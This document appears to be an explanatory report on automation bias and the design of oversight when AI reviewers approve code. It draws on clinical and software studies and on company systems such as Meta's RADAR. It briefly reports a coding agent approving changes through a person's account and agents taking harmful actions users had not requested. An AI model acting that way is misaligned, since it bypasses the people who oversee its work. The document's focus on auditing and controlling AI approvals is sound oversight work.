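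Knowing a machine's verdict can make people check less or doubt their own judgement. This is called automation bias, and researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, where someone fails to look because the machine flagged nothing, from errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong verdict despite having evidence against it.

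With the shop's faulty refund change, a colleague who sees "approved" and never opens the code makes an error of omission. A colleague who reads the code, wonders whether `order.date` is really the delivery date, and signs anyway, assuming the AI has checked, makes an error of commission. More time might help the person who didn't look, but it would do little for the one who looked and discounted what they saw.

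### The study of 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested how well people do the same job of allowing or blocking an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Auto mode judged the same commands.

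The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one stopped a command that the other let through, and subtraction gives the remaining cells of the table.

| | Auto mode blocks | Auto mode allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocks | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column is the most useful for a release decision. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, the testers stopped 6, or about 5%, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 11%. Requiring a tester to confirm everything auto mode allowed would have reduced the number of dangerous commands getting through only from 116 to 110.

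Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness. Users may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they have spotted a danger. Users' settings are better evidence that they are tired of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

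Anthropic gives no figure for how often the testers blocked harmless commands. If they approved 97% of harmless commands, the same rate at which users approve prompts in general, their approval had a likelihood ratio of 0.97 / 0.864, or about 1.1, which makes it almost no evidence that a command was safe.

The exact numbers may be off for several reasons. Anthropic was testing its own product and gains if the product looks better than its users. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than a programmer working with their own files. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and in March the same product had missed 17% of real overeager actions. Even so, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain the entire gap of 75 percentage points.

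A second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

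The testers never saw an AI verdict, so the study measures prompt fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests, rather than automation bias. It shows that people can be a weak check even without an AI verdict to rely on. Measuring how a verdict affects people requires experiments that show them AI verdicts, including some wrong ones.

### Doctors who saw wrong advice

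*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. In it, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors had access to error-free recommendations, while the other half had access to a set in which the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted the AI.

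Doctors given sound recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly wrong ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases for doctors with sound recommendations and in 76.1% for the others. These averages cover all six cases, but the others received flawed advice on only three. If both groups did equally well on the remaining three, the loss on the cases with flawed advice was about twice the average difference.

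All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so training of this kind doesn't remove the problem. The trial shows that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but it had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how they would have done on their own.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a reader study by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was stronger. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

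| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Correct suggestions presumably also helped, so the harm from wrong ones accounts for only part of the gap between the columns.

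*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers judged the same brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI had wrongly marked a harmless structure, inexperienced readers called 23% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read without AI. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both with and without AI. The AI's errors were false alarms, which at a release gate would lead people to reject sound work, a less dangerous mistake than approving unsafe work.

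### How much a second reader catches

In breast screening, a second radiologist often checks the first one's reading, much as a person might check an AI reviewer's approval. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned either a commercial AI system or one of five radiologists as the first reader. Four other radiologists then reviewed the mammograms of 220 women and could keep or dismiss the first reader's marks or add their own. Half the time, they knew whether the first reader was a person or the AI.

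The first reader missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader found it in 20 of them (38%). Second readers did better with false alarms, correcting 193 of 394 (49%). Second readers also raised a false alarm in 55 of the 998 readings where the first reader had correctly marked nothing suspicious. These counts combine human and AI first readers.

The radiologists did not defer to the AI more than to colleagues. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that they overturned it were about twice as high if it came from the AI than if it came from a colleague. But the difference came mainly from dismissing the AI's false alarms, so it is not good evidence that they looked harder for cancers the AI had missed. Telling them who had done the first reading raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%.

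Sossavi and colleagues never had the second readers work without the first reader's marks, so it is unclear why both readers missed some cancers. Those cancers may have been hard to see, or the absence of a mark may have discouraged the second reader from looking more closely.

The table applies these results to the 830 changes that the AI reviewer approved, 20 of which were faulty. The results come from other kinds of work, so they illustrate a range and don't predict what a code reviewer would do. The last row is an invented case in which a person is as accurate as the AI reviewer but misses different faults.

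| How the person behaves | Faulty work signed | Sound work signed | Likelihood ratio of the signature | Faulty among the released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 2.4% |
| Like the testers at permission prompts | 95% | 97% | 1.02 | 2.4% |
| Like the second readers of mammograms | 62% | 94% | 1.5 | 1.6% |
| As accurate as the AI, with independent misses | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | 0.5% |

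If an organisation plans for the result in the last row but gets the result in the second, its released work has four or five times as many faults as it expected.

### Programmers who start from an AI review

The most direct experiment on code reviewers is in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), which used GPT-4, now an old model. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 issues, from duplicated code to logic bugs, in 12 small programs. They then had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews, some from scratch and others starting from a list of issues that GPT-4 had found.

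Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted issues. GPT-4's lists contained 42% on average, yet developers who started from those lists also ended with a median of 50%. If the developers and GPT-4 had missed issues independently, together they would have found about 71%. Some of the shortfall probably came from issues that were hard for both, but the lists also seem to have limited the developers' search. Developers who started from a list kept 89% of GPT-4's points and mostly commented on the lines it had pointed to. Across all reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who worked alone.

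This looks like the omission form of automation bias. Nothing in the lists indicated that the rest of the code was sound, but the developers added little beyond them. The lists didn't save time either, since reviews took a median of 42 minutes with the AI's list and 37 without it. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the study could have missed moderate differences.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also call over-reliance on their code reviewer "a serious risk". They report that fewer merged changes now need later bug fixes, which is encouraging, but they do not measure how closely people still read the code. The reviewer's low rate of false alarms may add to the risk, because people who trust it more are more likely to assume that code is safe when it raises no problems.

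In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) varied how much the AI explained. They showed 34 participants nine pull requests, each with GPT-4o's advice to accept or reject.

| What participants saw | Followed the advice | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The advice alone | 66.7% | 3.41 |
| The advice and its reasons | 89.2% | 3.77 |
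| Also explanations attached to lines of code | 77.5% | 3.99 |

People most often followed a format other than the one they trusted most. Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations gave people more to object to. One participant overruled a recommendation after noticing that the accompanying argument contradicted it. However, the drop from 89.2% to 77.5% could be due to chance, and a programming error spread the pull requests unevenly across the formats.

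Because the advice in this experiment was always right, the study can't show whether a format that makes people follow good advice more often also makes them follow bad advice more often.

People also struggle to judge the evidence an AI supplies. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are short statements of what must be true when a program runs. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both. If every wrong judgement of an incorrect assertion means accepting it, they were about 1.5 times as likely to accept a correct assertion as an incorrect one (a likelihood ratio of 0.74 / 0.51). A person who only reads an AI reviewer's tests may therefore add little evidence, and should also work out the expected result from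 the requirement.

### The quality of ordinary human approvals

Before AI reviewers arrived, human approvals often came with little evidence of review. In *The Merge Is the Signature*, Voss cites a 2024 study of five large software projects in which 64.7% of pull requests were approved without a single review comment. Developers were also more likely to push further commits after such approvals, so the approved version was not always the one that merged. A sound change may need no comments, so when there are none, the record can't show whether anyone read the code.

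*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, while the company tried to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Early in the period | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
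| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| With an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of human-reviewed changes with no written comment rose from about 56% to 69%. Reverts did not become more common, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though many faults never lead to a revert. After the company set its target, changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Workload seems a likelier explanation for the decline in comments than trust in AI.

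A widely quoted figure suggests that people become more lenient towards AI-written code as they review more of it. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Both approval rates look low because most reviews were comments without a verdict. Buenahora of Cortex, which sells tools to engineering teams, repeats the approval figures in *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (2026).

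People wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June.

Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that approvals rose because people got used to approving and inspected less. The agents also improved during 2025, though, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the calendar date, and experience predicted approvals better. But the two rise together for every reviewer, and the researchers didn't measure code quality, so they couldn't tell whether reviewers were right to approve more.

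Other counts suggest that people are paying less attention, but they don't establish why. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that by June 2026, human comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use. They had fallen to 46% for other changes, so the decline isn't limited to those with detectable AI use. Longer changes would also lower the rate, even if people left as many comments on each one. Among open-source changes that people wrote with AI in code they had not previously owned, about 80% merged without any explicit review, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026).

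When an organisation decides whether an AI reviewer is good enough to replace a person, the fair comparison is with the approvals its people actually give on a busy day. It can test both its people and the AI on work with known faults.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias, and disregard or reverse that output.

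The duty covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk. These include marking students' exams and many AI systems in medical devices, but not ordinary code review. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Whether the duty already binds a particular system depends on that amendment, and an organisation can check the dates in the current text of the Act.

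Awareness is a modest requirement. The doctors in Pakistan had studied how to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. An organisation could meet the requirement with a training course and an on-screen warning, and its people might still sign off on nearly everything.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The best-supported approach is to have people judge the work before they see the AI's verdict. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images, then saw the AI's feedback and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. Accuracy fell much more in the mammogram study, where radiologists saw the AI's suggestion from the start, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

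The remaining loss comes from people who abandon a correct first answer. A release gate can prevent this by recording the person's first judgement. If they objected, the gate holds the work until someone resolves the objection with evidence, even if the AI approved. Tufano and colleagues also recommend using the AI's review only after a manual one, and note that this saves no time.

There is only weak evidence that showing people the AI's findings without a verdict is safer. Buenahora describes a review bot at Cortex that can request changes but never approves, so a person always signs, but she gives no results on missed faults. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers saw findings without a verdict and still stayed close to the AI's list. Cortex's bot also labels each change with the human effort it needs, from minimal to high. A "minimal" label is a kind of approval and could discourage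 people from looking in the same way.

Making fewer decisions should reduce fatigue. People reject 3% of prompts and 39% of plans in Claude Code, which fits this idea, though the two requests differ in more than size. A decision can also be too large to review well. Buenahora cites a study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers found far fewer defects when they had more than 200 to 400 lines to read in one sitting, or read faster than about 500 lines an hour. At 500 lines an hour, reading the 830 approved changes would take 332 hours if each had 200 lines, and reading one in ten would take 33 hours. It makes more sense to ask people for a few decisions about plans and small, complete changes than to combine many small approvals into one very large one.

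Voss wants teams to put in writing that whoever approves a change will be held responsible if it fails. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they valued clear statements of ownership before approving AI-written changes. The survey recorded their preferences and did not show that a named owner catches more faults. Giving one agent responsibility for the whole did help the AI teams in Srinivasan and colleagues' study, but that agent could also change any file. A person who is held responsible but lacks the time or authority to stop a release seems unlikely to do better than anyone else.

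Planted faults can show whether any of these remedies works. Airports use this method when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Planted faults may also keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find. Anthropic's experiment shows that a planted danger can measure attention, but each person saw only one, so the experiment couldn't show whether regular planting improves attention.

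A team can use seeded faults to separate automation bias from fatigue:

1. Collect 120 faults that the AI reviewer has approved, and mix them into ordinary work. Tell the reviewers that some of the work will contain planted faults, but not which.
2. Choose 60 of them at random to appear with the AI's approval. Show the other 60 without it. Treat the sound work in the same way.
3. Count how many faults people stop in each group, and how much sound work they reject.
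4. Withdraw every planted fault before release.

Suppose people stop 30 of 60 faults when they can't see the AI's approval and 15 of 60 when they can. The difference is 25 percentage points, give or take about 17, so seeing the approval is almost certainly making them less careful. If they sign 95% of sound work in both groups, showing them the approval lowers the likelihood ratio of their signature from 1.9 to about 1.3. The team should hide the approval until people have recorded their own judgement. If people stop only 5 faults in each group, hiding the approval won't help, and the team should look at how much work each person has to review.

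## Deciding what may be released without a person

### When a person's review is worth its cost

A team can skip a person's review of work that an AI reviewer has already approved when

chance of a fault after approval × loss from the fault × share of such faults a person would catch < cost of the person's time

In the earlier example, 2.4% of the changes that the AI reviewer approves are faulty. Suppose each fault costs $5,000 and a person would catch half of them. Having a person review each approved change then saves an average of 0.024 × $5,000 × 0.5 = $60 per change. If the review takes $40 of the person's time, it is worth doing unless the loss per fault is below about $3,300.

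The loss depends heavily on how easily the team can undo the damage. Suppose a faulty change costs $500 for every hour it is live. If the team learns of the fault from customers after ten hours, it loses $5,000. If automatic monitoring finds the fault and the team switches the change off within an hour, it loses $500. But reverting code doesn't restore deleted records, recall an email or bring back money the company has paid out.

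| What the fault does | Loss | Value of a person's review | Decision at $40 a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a page for one hour | $500 | $6 | Skip the person |
| Breaks a page for ten hours | $5,000 | $60 | Keep the person |
| Deletes customer records for good | $200,000 | $2,400 | Keep the person |

Using one average loss for all changes can lead to many unnecessary reviews. Suppose ordinary faults cost $1,000, and one approved change in 10,000 destroys data worth $2 million. The ordinary faults make a review worth $12 and the rare data loss adds $100, so a team using the average would have a person review everything. But if only 5% of changes can touch customer data, a review is worth about $2,000 for those changes and $12 for the rest. A team that can reliably tell the two groups apart can skip 95% of its reviews.

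The team also needs to measure what share of the bad approved changes a person would catch. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped about 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode had allowed. At that rate, the $60 review is worth $6, because it reduces the expected loss from an approved change from 0.024 × $5,000 = $120 to $114. The review's low value doesn't make the release safe. If the expected loss is too high, the team needs a better check or a way to limit the damage.

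The rule doesn't account for the delay caused by waiting for a review, or for what people learn by reading each other's code. Adams and colleagues warn that this learning could decline as automated review expands.

### How Meta's RADAR works

Meta's AI reviewer is one part of a larger system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which decides which changes can merge without a person. Adams and colleagues describe these steps:

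1. RADAR sorts changes by source. If an ordinary program makes the same fully specified edit everywhere, people approve the program once and its changes skip AI review. AI-generated changes each need their own review. Meta's AI tool for bulk edits works from stored prompts, and each prompt needs a clean 60-day record and has a daily limit on how many changes it may merge. Human authors need a suitable role and a place on an on-call rota.
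2. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under US financial reporting law, and code that requires extra reviews. For human authors, the rules also exclude certain files and phrases, and any change that someone has already rejected.
3. A learned model scores how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in the live service. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify. The limit is 20% for most AI sources and 50% for those with a strong safety record.
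4. The AI reviewer reads the change. It can accept only if it is confident enough and every part of the change is of a safe kind. A possible bug, a security hole, slow code or a substantial change of structure sends the work to a person.
5. Ordinary programs run a final set of fixed checks. For human-written changes, a stricter stage then decides whether a colleague must still review the change after it merges.
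6. AI-generated changes merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. Human authors can merge at once or wait for a colleague.

Meta built the risk score from Llama, its own language model, and at first used it to let low-risk changes through when teams had stopped releases for busy periods such as holiday shopping. Meta's divisions can set their own limits, and one has relaxed its limit for automated changes so far that it relies on the AI reviewer instead.

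RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. According to Adams and colleagues, the changes that RADAR reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

### Why these ratios don't measure the AI reviewer

RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Suppose low-risk changes cause one incident per 10,000 changes, all others cause 50 per 10,000, and the AI reviewer approves every low-risk change without reading it.

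| Changes | Number | Incidents | Incidents per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, approved by the AI | 300,000 | 30 | 1 |
| All others | 300,000 | 1,500 | 50 |

Approved changes have one fiftieth the incident rate of the others, the same ratio as at Meta, although the reviewer contributed nothing. A reviewer that rejected 40% of the low-risk changes at random would also produce this ratio.

Meta's risk score alone could account for much of the gap. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the score flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 6 times the average rate and the rest at 0.44 times, a 13-fold difference before any AI review. RADAR mostly accepts changes from well below that cut-off, where the risk is presumably lower still.

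The ratios also cover every change RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. If none of those merged by another route, nobody could have reverted them, and the revert rate for the changes RADAR did merge would be just over half the rate for other changes instead of a third. The totals may also include the mechanical edits that skip AI review.

Meta relaxed a risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say that safety remained stable, but they give a single pair of ratios for the whole period, so readers can't compare the incident rate before and after Meta relaxed the limit.

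Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of the general problems. They don't present the ratios as a causal estimate, because nobody assigned changes to RADAR at random. Engineers fix some faults without declaring an incident and revert some changes as a precaution. When several changes merge close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused a failure. Meta also tests heavily and releases in stages, so the same system might do worse elsewhere.

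A footnote in the paper bears more directly on whether to skip human review. Experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the footnote is loosely worded. Under the cost rule, the value of human review for these changes would then be close to zero. But Adams and colleagues don't say how many incidents there were. If there were ten, people might still catch as many as 26% of such faults. The experts also judged in hindsight what a reviewer would have missed, which is much weaker evidence than giving reviewers the faulty changes and counting how many they catch.

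### What other companies report

Several other companies have published results from letting AI approve changes. They built the systems they report on, and some sell AI tools for programmers.

On the team that makes Claude Code, a model decides whether each change needs approval from zero, one or two people. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the other checks. Claude runs the tests, groups of agents look for bugs and vote on each other's findings, and a separate security review can block the merge. Employees then use the new version before customers do. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that some files always need a person's approval, including those for billing, automatic updates and test configuration.

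From June to September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share that people reverted fell by over 40%. Doubling the number of changes while cutting the revert rate by 40% would still produce 20% more reverts. The figures also cover all of the team's changes, whoever approved them, and the models improved over the same months. Wang doesn't report how many changes merge without a person. The team wants most changes to involve no more than one person, who can be the author.

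Vercel merges 58% of the changes to its largest codebase without a human reviewer. A model sorts changes by risk. Any change to 100 or more files counts as high-risk, and changes to certain parts of the code always need a human reviewer. The model rated 92% of security changes as high-risk, so the other 8% could merge without review. It rates a change as low-risk if it finds no evidence of danger, so it can miss faults that depend on code outside its input.

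Of 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, none had to be reverted, compared with 2 of 513 that people still reviewed. Vercel reasonably says it could not measure a difference. If both groups had the same underlying revert rate, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. Engineers also chose which changes to have reviewed, and may have picked the ones they were less sure of.

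The effect on the remaining reviews may matter more. Vercel's reviewers went from checking 13 changes each per week to just over 5, and the share of high-risk changes on which they raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Some of those concerns may have been false alarms. But if people catch more when they review less, skipping human review of the safest changes makes the remaining reviews more valuable. Even so, attention can lapse. In the one rollback that involved an incident, the model had correctly rated the change as high-risk, and a person approved it.

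Intercom lets its AI reviewer approve over 19% of changes to its two main codebases. The reviewer refuses changes that are too large, complex or broad, so engineers have a reason to split them up. In a pilot, it approved just over 100 changes, and none were reverted. Intercom also reports that downtime from faulty changes fell 35% while its releases doubled, but that figure covers all changes, not just those the AI approved, and much else changed over the same period. Most of its largest outages didn't come from changes to product code, so no code reviewer could have prevented them.

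At Customer.io, which makes customer messaging software, AI approves over 60% of changes. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, explains that the system first rates how complex a change is, then raises the rating if the change touches a sensitive area such as permissions. Good tests and a plan for undoing the change raise the system's confidence, but they never lower the complexity rating. A major architectural change therefore goes to a person even if its author has tested it well.

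Customer.io counted no production incidents in 500 approvals. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. If each incident costs $50,000 and a person would prevent half of them, a review would be worth $150 at that rate. A $40 review isn't worthwhile if the rate is below 0.16%, but showing that would take about 1,900 approvals in a row without an incident.

| Team | Share merged or approved without a human reviewer | What goes to a person | Reported result | Highest rate consistent with it |
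|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Not published | Changes rated as risky, and all changes to billing, updates and test configuration | Share reverted fell by over 40% | |
| Vercel | 58% | Payments, authentication, data integrity, security, infrastructure | 0 of 671 reverted | 0.45% |
| Intercom | Over 19% | Large, complex or broad changes | 0 of just over 100 reverted | 3% |
| Customer.io | Over 60% | Architecture, infrastructure, breaking changes | 0 incidents in 500 | 0.6% |

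The shares in the table are weak evidence of which reviewer is best. A company's share can be higher because its rules are looser or because more of its work is routine. Reverts and incidents also measure different things.

Ona, which sells AI tools for programmers, lets an AI approve low-risk changes. A person still merges each change, but doesn't have to read it first. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) lists six conditions for AI approval. The change must be under 1,000 lines and must not touch login or permission checks, databases, infrastructure, monitoring, or the format of messages between programs. Engineers can't declare their own changes low-risk, because that would tempt them to game the rule. Ona merged about three times as many changes in the four weeks after it started using AI approval, but Stark doesn't report how many were faulty.

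### Approval settings in public tools

Projects outside these companies can now set up similar systems. In May 2026, the team behind PyTorch, an open-source library for machine learning, published a plan to build its own version of RADAR. By November the system was running as GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

PyTorch (2026) allows AI approval only for changes written by maintainers who can already approve changes to the same files, because RADAR depends on trusting the author. The project says it doesn't intend to lower its standard for merging. It calls RADAR's approvals inside Meta good but gives no figures. Even Meta's results don't cover this use, because RADAR at Meta excludes open-source code.

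On GitHub, administrators who let Copilot's approvals count can choose which file paths it may approve, so they could allow it to approve documentation but not payment code. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a similar system, in which a policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each path and where Claude may approve. If several rules apply, the strictest one counts. The system reads the policy from the main branch, which should stop authors from loosening the rules in the change under review.

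An organisation that still wants a person's approval on some paths has to require it explicitly. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* warns that if a rule sets only a minimum number of approvals, GitHub can count a bot's approval towards it. It recommends giving every path a human owner, requiring that owner's approval, and keeping the owner's login details away from agents. The last precaution would have helped at Manji's company, where a coding agent approved changes through his account.

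### Isolating what the reviewer contributes

None of these reports shows how much the AI reviewer adds to the rules around it, or how much a person would add to the AI reviewer. A team needs a different comparison to measure each.

To measure how many faults human review prevents, the team can take AI-approved changes in one risk band and send a randomly chosen half to a person. Experts later examine changes from both groups without knowing which group each change came from. For changes that went to a person, they count only the faults that the person let through. Suppose they find faults in 2.4% of the changes that skipped the person and 1.2% of the others. The difference means that the person prevents a fault in 1.2% of changes, which saves $60 per change if each fault costs $5,000. This difference reflects both the chance of a fault and the share of faults that a person catches, so the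 team doesn't need to estimate them separately.

The team can measure what the AI reviewer adds by running it silently while people make the decisions as before. Experts then examine random samples of the changes it would have approved and those it would have rejected, in the versions the AI saw. If 2% of each group is faulty, the reviewer adds nothing within that risk band, even if 2% is an acceptable rate. Vercel ran its risk model silently at first, which required most of the preparation this test would need.

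Both comparisons should stay within one risk band. If the team compares approved low-risk changes with rejected high-risk ones, it repeats the problem with Meta's ratios.

Incidents are usually too rare to use as the outcome when testing whether a person's review helps. If incidents occur once in 10,000 changes, the team needs about 470,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that review halves the rate. Only a company on Meta's scale could run that test. Detecting a drop in the fault rate from 2.4% to 1.2% with the same chance takes about 1,900 changes in each group, but experts would have to examine all 3,800, which is too many for most teams. Those teams can instead estimate the fault rate from a smaller audit and plant known faults to estimate the share that people catch.

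### Auditing a random sample of approvals

A random audit shows what the AI reviewer lets through on real work. Suppose a team has 830 AI approvals a month. Reviewing each one at $40 would cost $33,200 a month. If experts instead examined 50 a month closely, at $200 each, the audit would cost $10,000 a month and cover 300 approvals in six months.

The team can sample sensitive changes more heavily, but must then weight the results. In this invented example, the experts examine more sensitive changes than routine ones:

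| Type of change | Approvals in six months | Audited | Faults found | Fault rate | Value of a person's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 4,200 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | $21 |
| Sensitive | 780 | 180 | 9 | 5% | $125 |

The audit found 10 faults in 300 changes, or 3.3%, but this overstates the overall rate because the audit oversampled the riskier type. At the rates for each type, about 35 of the routine changes and 39 of the sensitive ones are faulty, or 1.5% of all approvals. The last column again assumes a loss of $5,000 and a person who catches half of the faults. Its figures suggest that a person should review the sensitive changes and can skip the routine ones.

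The estimate for routine changes is still uncertain, because one fault in 120 is consistent with a true rate of almost 4%. At that rate, a review would be worth nearly $100. If the team skips those reviews now, it should make the changes easy to undo and keep auditing.

The sample must be random. paddo had models from other companies re-review changes that Claude had already reviewed, and they found a serious bug in 29 of 51 cases. But 12 of the 29 cases came from one large change, some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review, and Claude judged which findings were real. The result is a good reason for an audit, but it doesn't measure how often Claude's approvals are wrong.

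### What to watch after release

An audit takes months to reveal a moderate change in the fault rate, so a team should also watch signals that arrive sooner. It should track them separately for each risk band and author, because an overall average can hide a problem in one group.

| Signal | What a change in it may mean |
|---|---|
| Reverts, rollbacks and incidents | More faults are getting through, or people have become quicker to undo changes |
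| Later fixes to code that the AI approved | Faults are getting through without causing a revert |
| The approval rate | A sudden rise may mean better work, a more lenient reviewer, or an author that has learned what passes |
| The number of small, related changes | Someone may be splitting a large change to stay under a size limit |
| Objections from engineers | The risk rules may be sorting some type of change wrongly |
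| Failed or unreadable reviews | The gate may be approving work that nothing has reviewed |

Someone has to respond to these signals. Intercom expects the engineer who ships a change to watch it go live and be ready to undo it, even if the AI approved it. Vercel put a link next to each risk rating so that engineers can report a wrong one, and confirmed mistakes become test cases for the model.

### When to withdraw the AI's authority

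A team should decide in advance what would make it stop relying on AI approval, since it will be tempted to explain away bad results once it depends on the speed. Vercel decided beforehand to end its experiment if reverts or rollbacks exceeded three times their usual rate, or if its engineers turned against the system.

A revert-rate limit based on all changes can be too loose for low-risk ones. Vercel's usual revert rate was 1.7%, and its limit was three times that, or 5.1%. The low-risk changes that people still reviewed had a revert rate of about 0.4%, so reverts among such changes could have become about 13 times as common before reaching the limit. Vercel also checked its final result against a stricter threshold of 1%.

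A team can calculate a tighter limit from its usual revert rate. Suppose 250 low-risk changes merge each week and 0.4% are usually reverted, or one a week on average. Four or more reverts would occur by chance in about 2% of weeks, so a limit of four would cause roughly one false alarm a year. If the true rate rose to 1.6%, the team would have a 57% chance of reaching the limit in the first week and an 81% chance within two weeks. A 5.1% limit would require 13 reverts in a week and would almost never detect that increase.

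These conditions would each justify withdrawing the AI's authority:

1. An approved change causes serious harm, or the reviewer approves a severe seeded fault. One case is enough to stop approvals for that type of change until the team understands the cause.
2. Reverts reach the weekly limit.
3. The audit shows that a person's review would now be worth more than it costs.
4. The reviewer's model, prompt or tools change. At Ona, Stark reports, replacing the AI model counts as a material change to the approval policy. The Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test and drops any change to its reviewer that doesn't raise the score, according to paddo.
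5. The author changes. A new coding model should start without the right to AI approval and earn it, as sources of AI-generated changes do at Meta.
6. The system can no longer record or read the reviewer's verdicts. Vercel's gate sends a change to a person if its model fails or returns an invalid answer.

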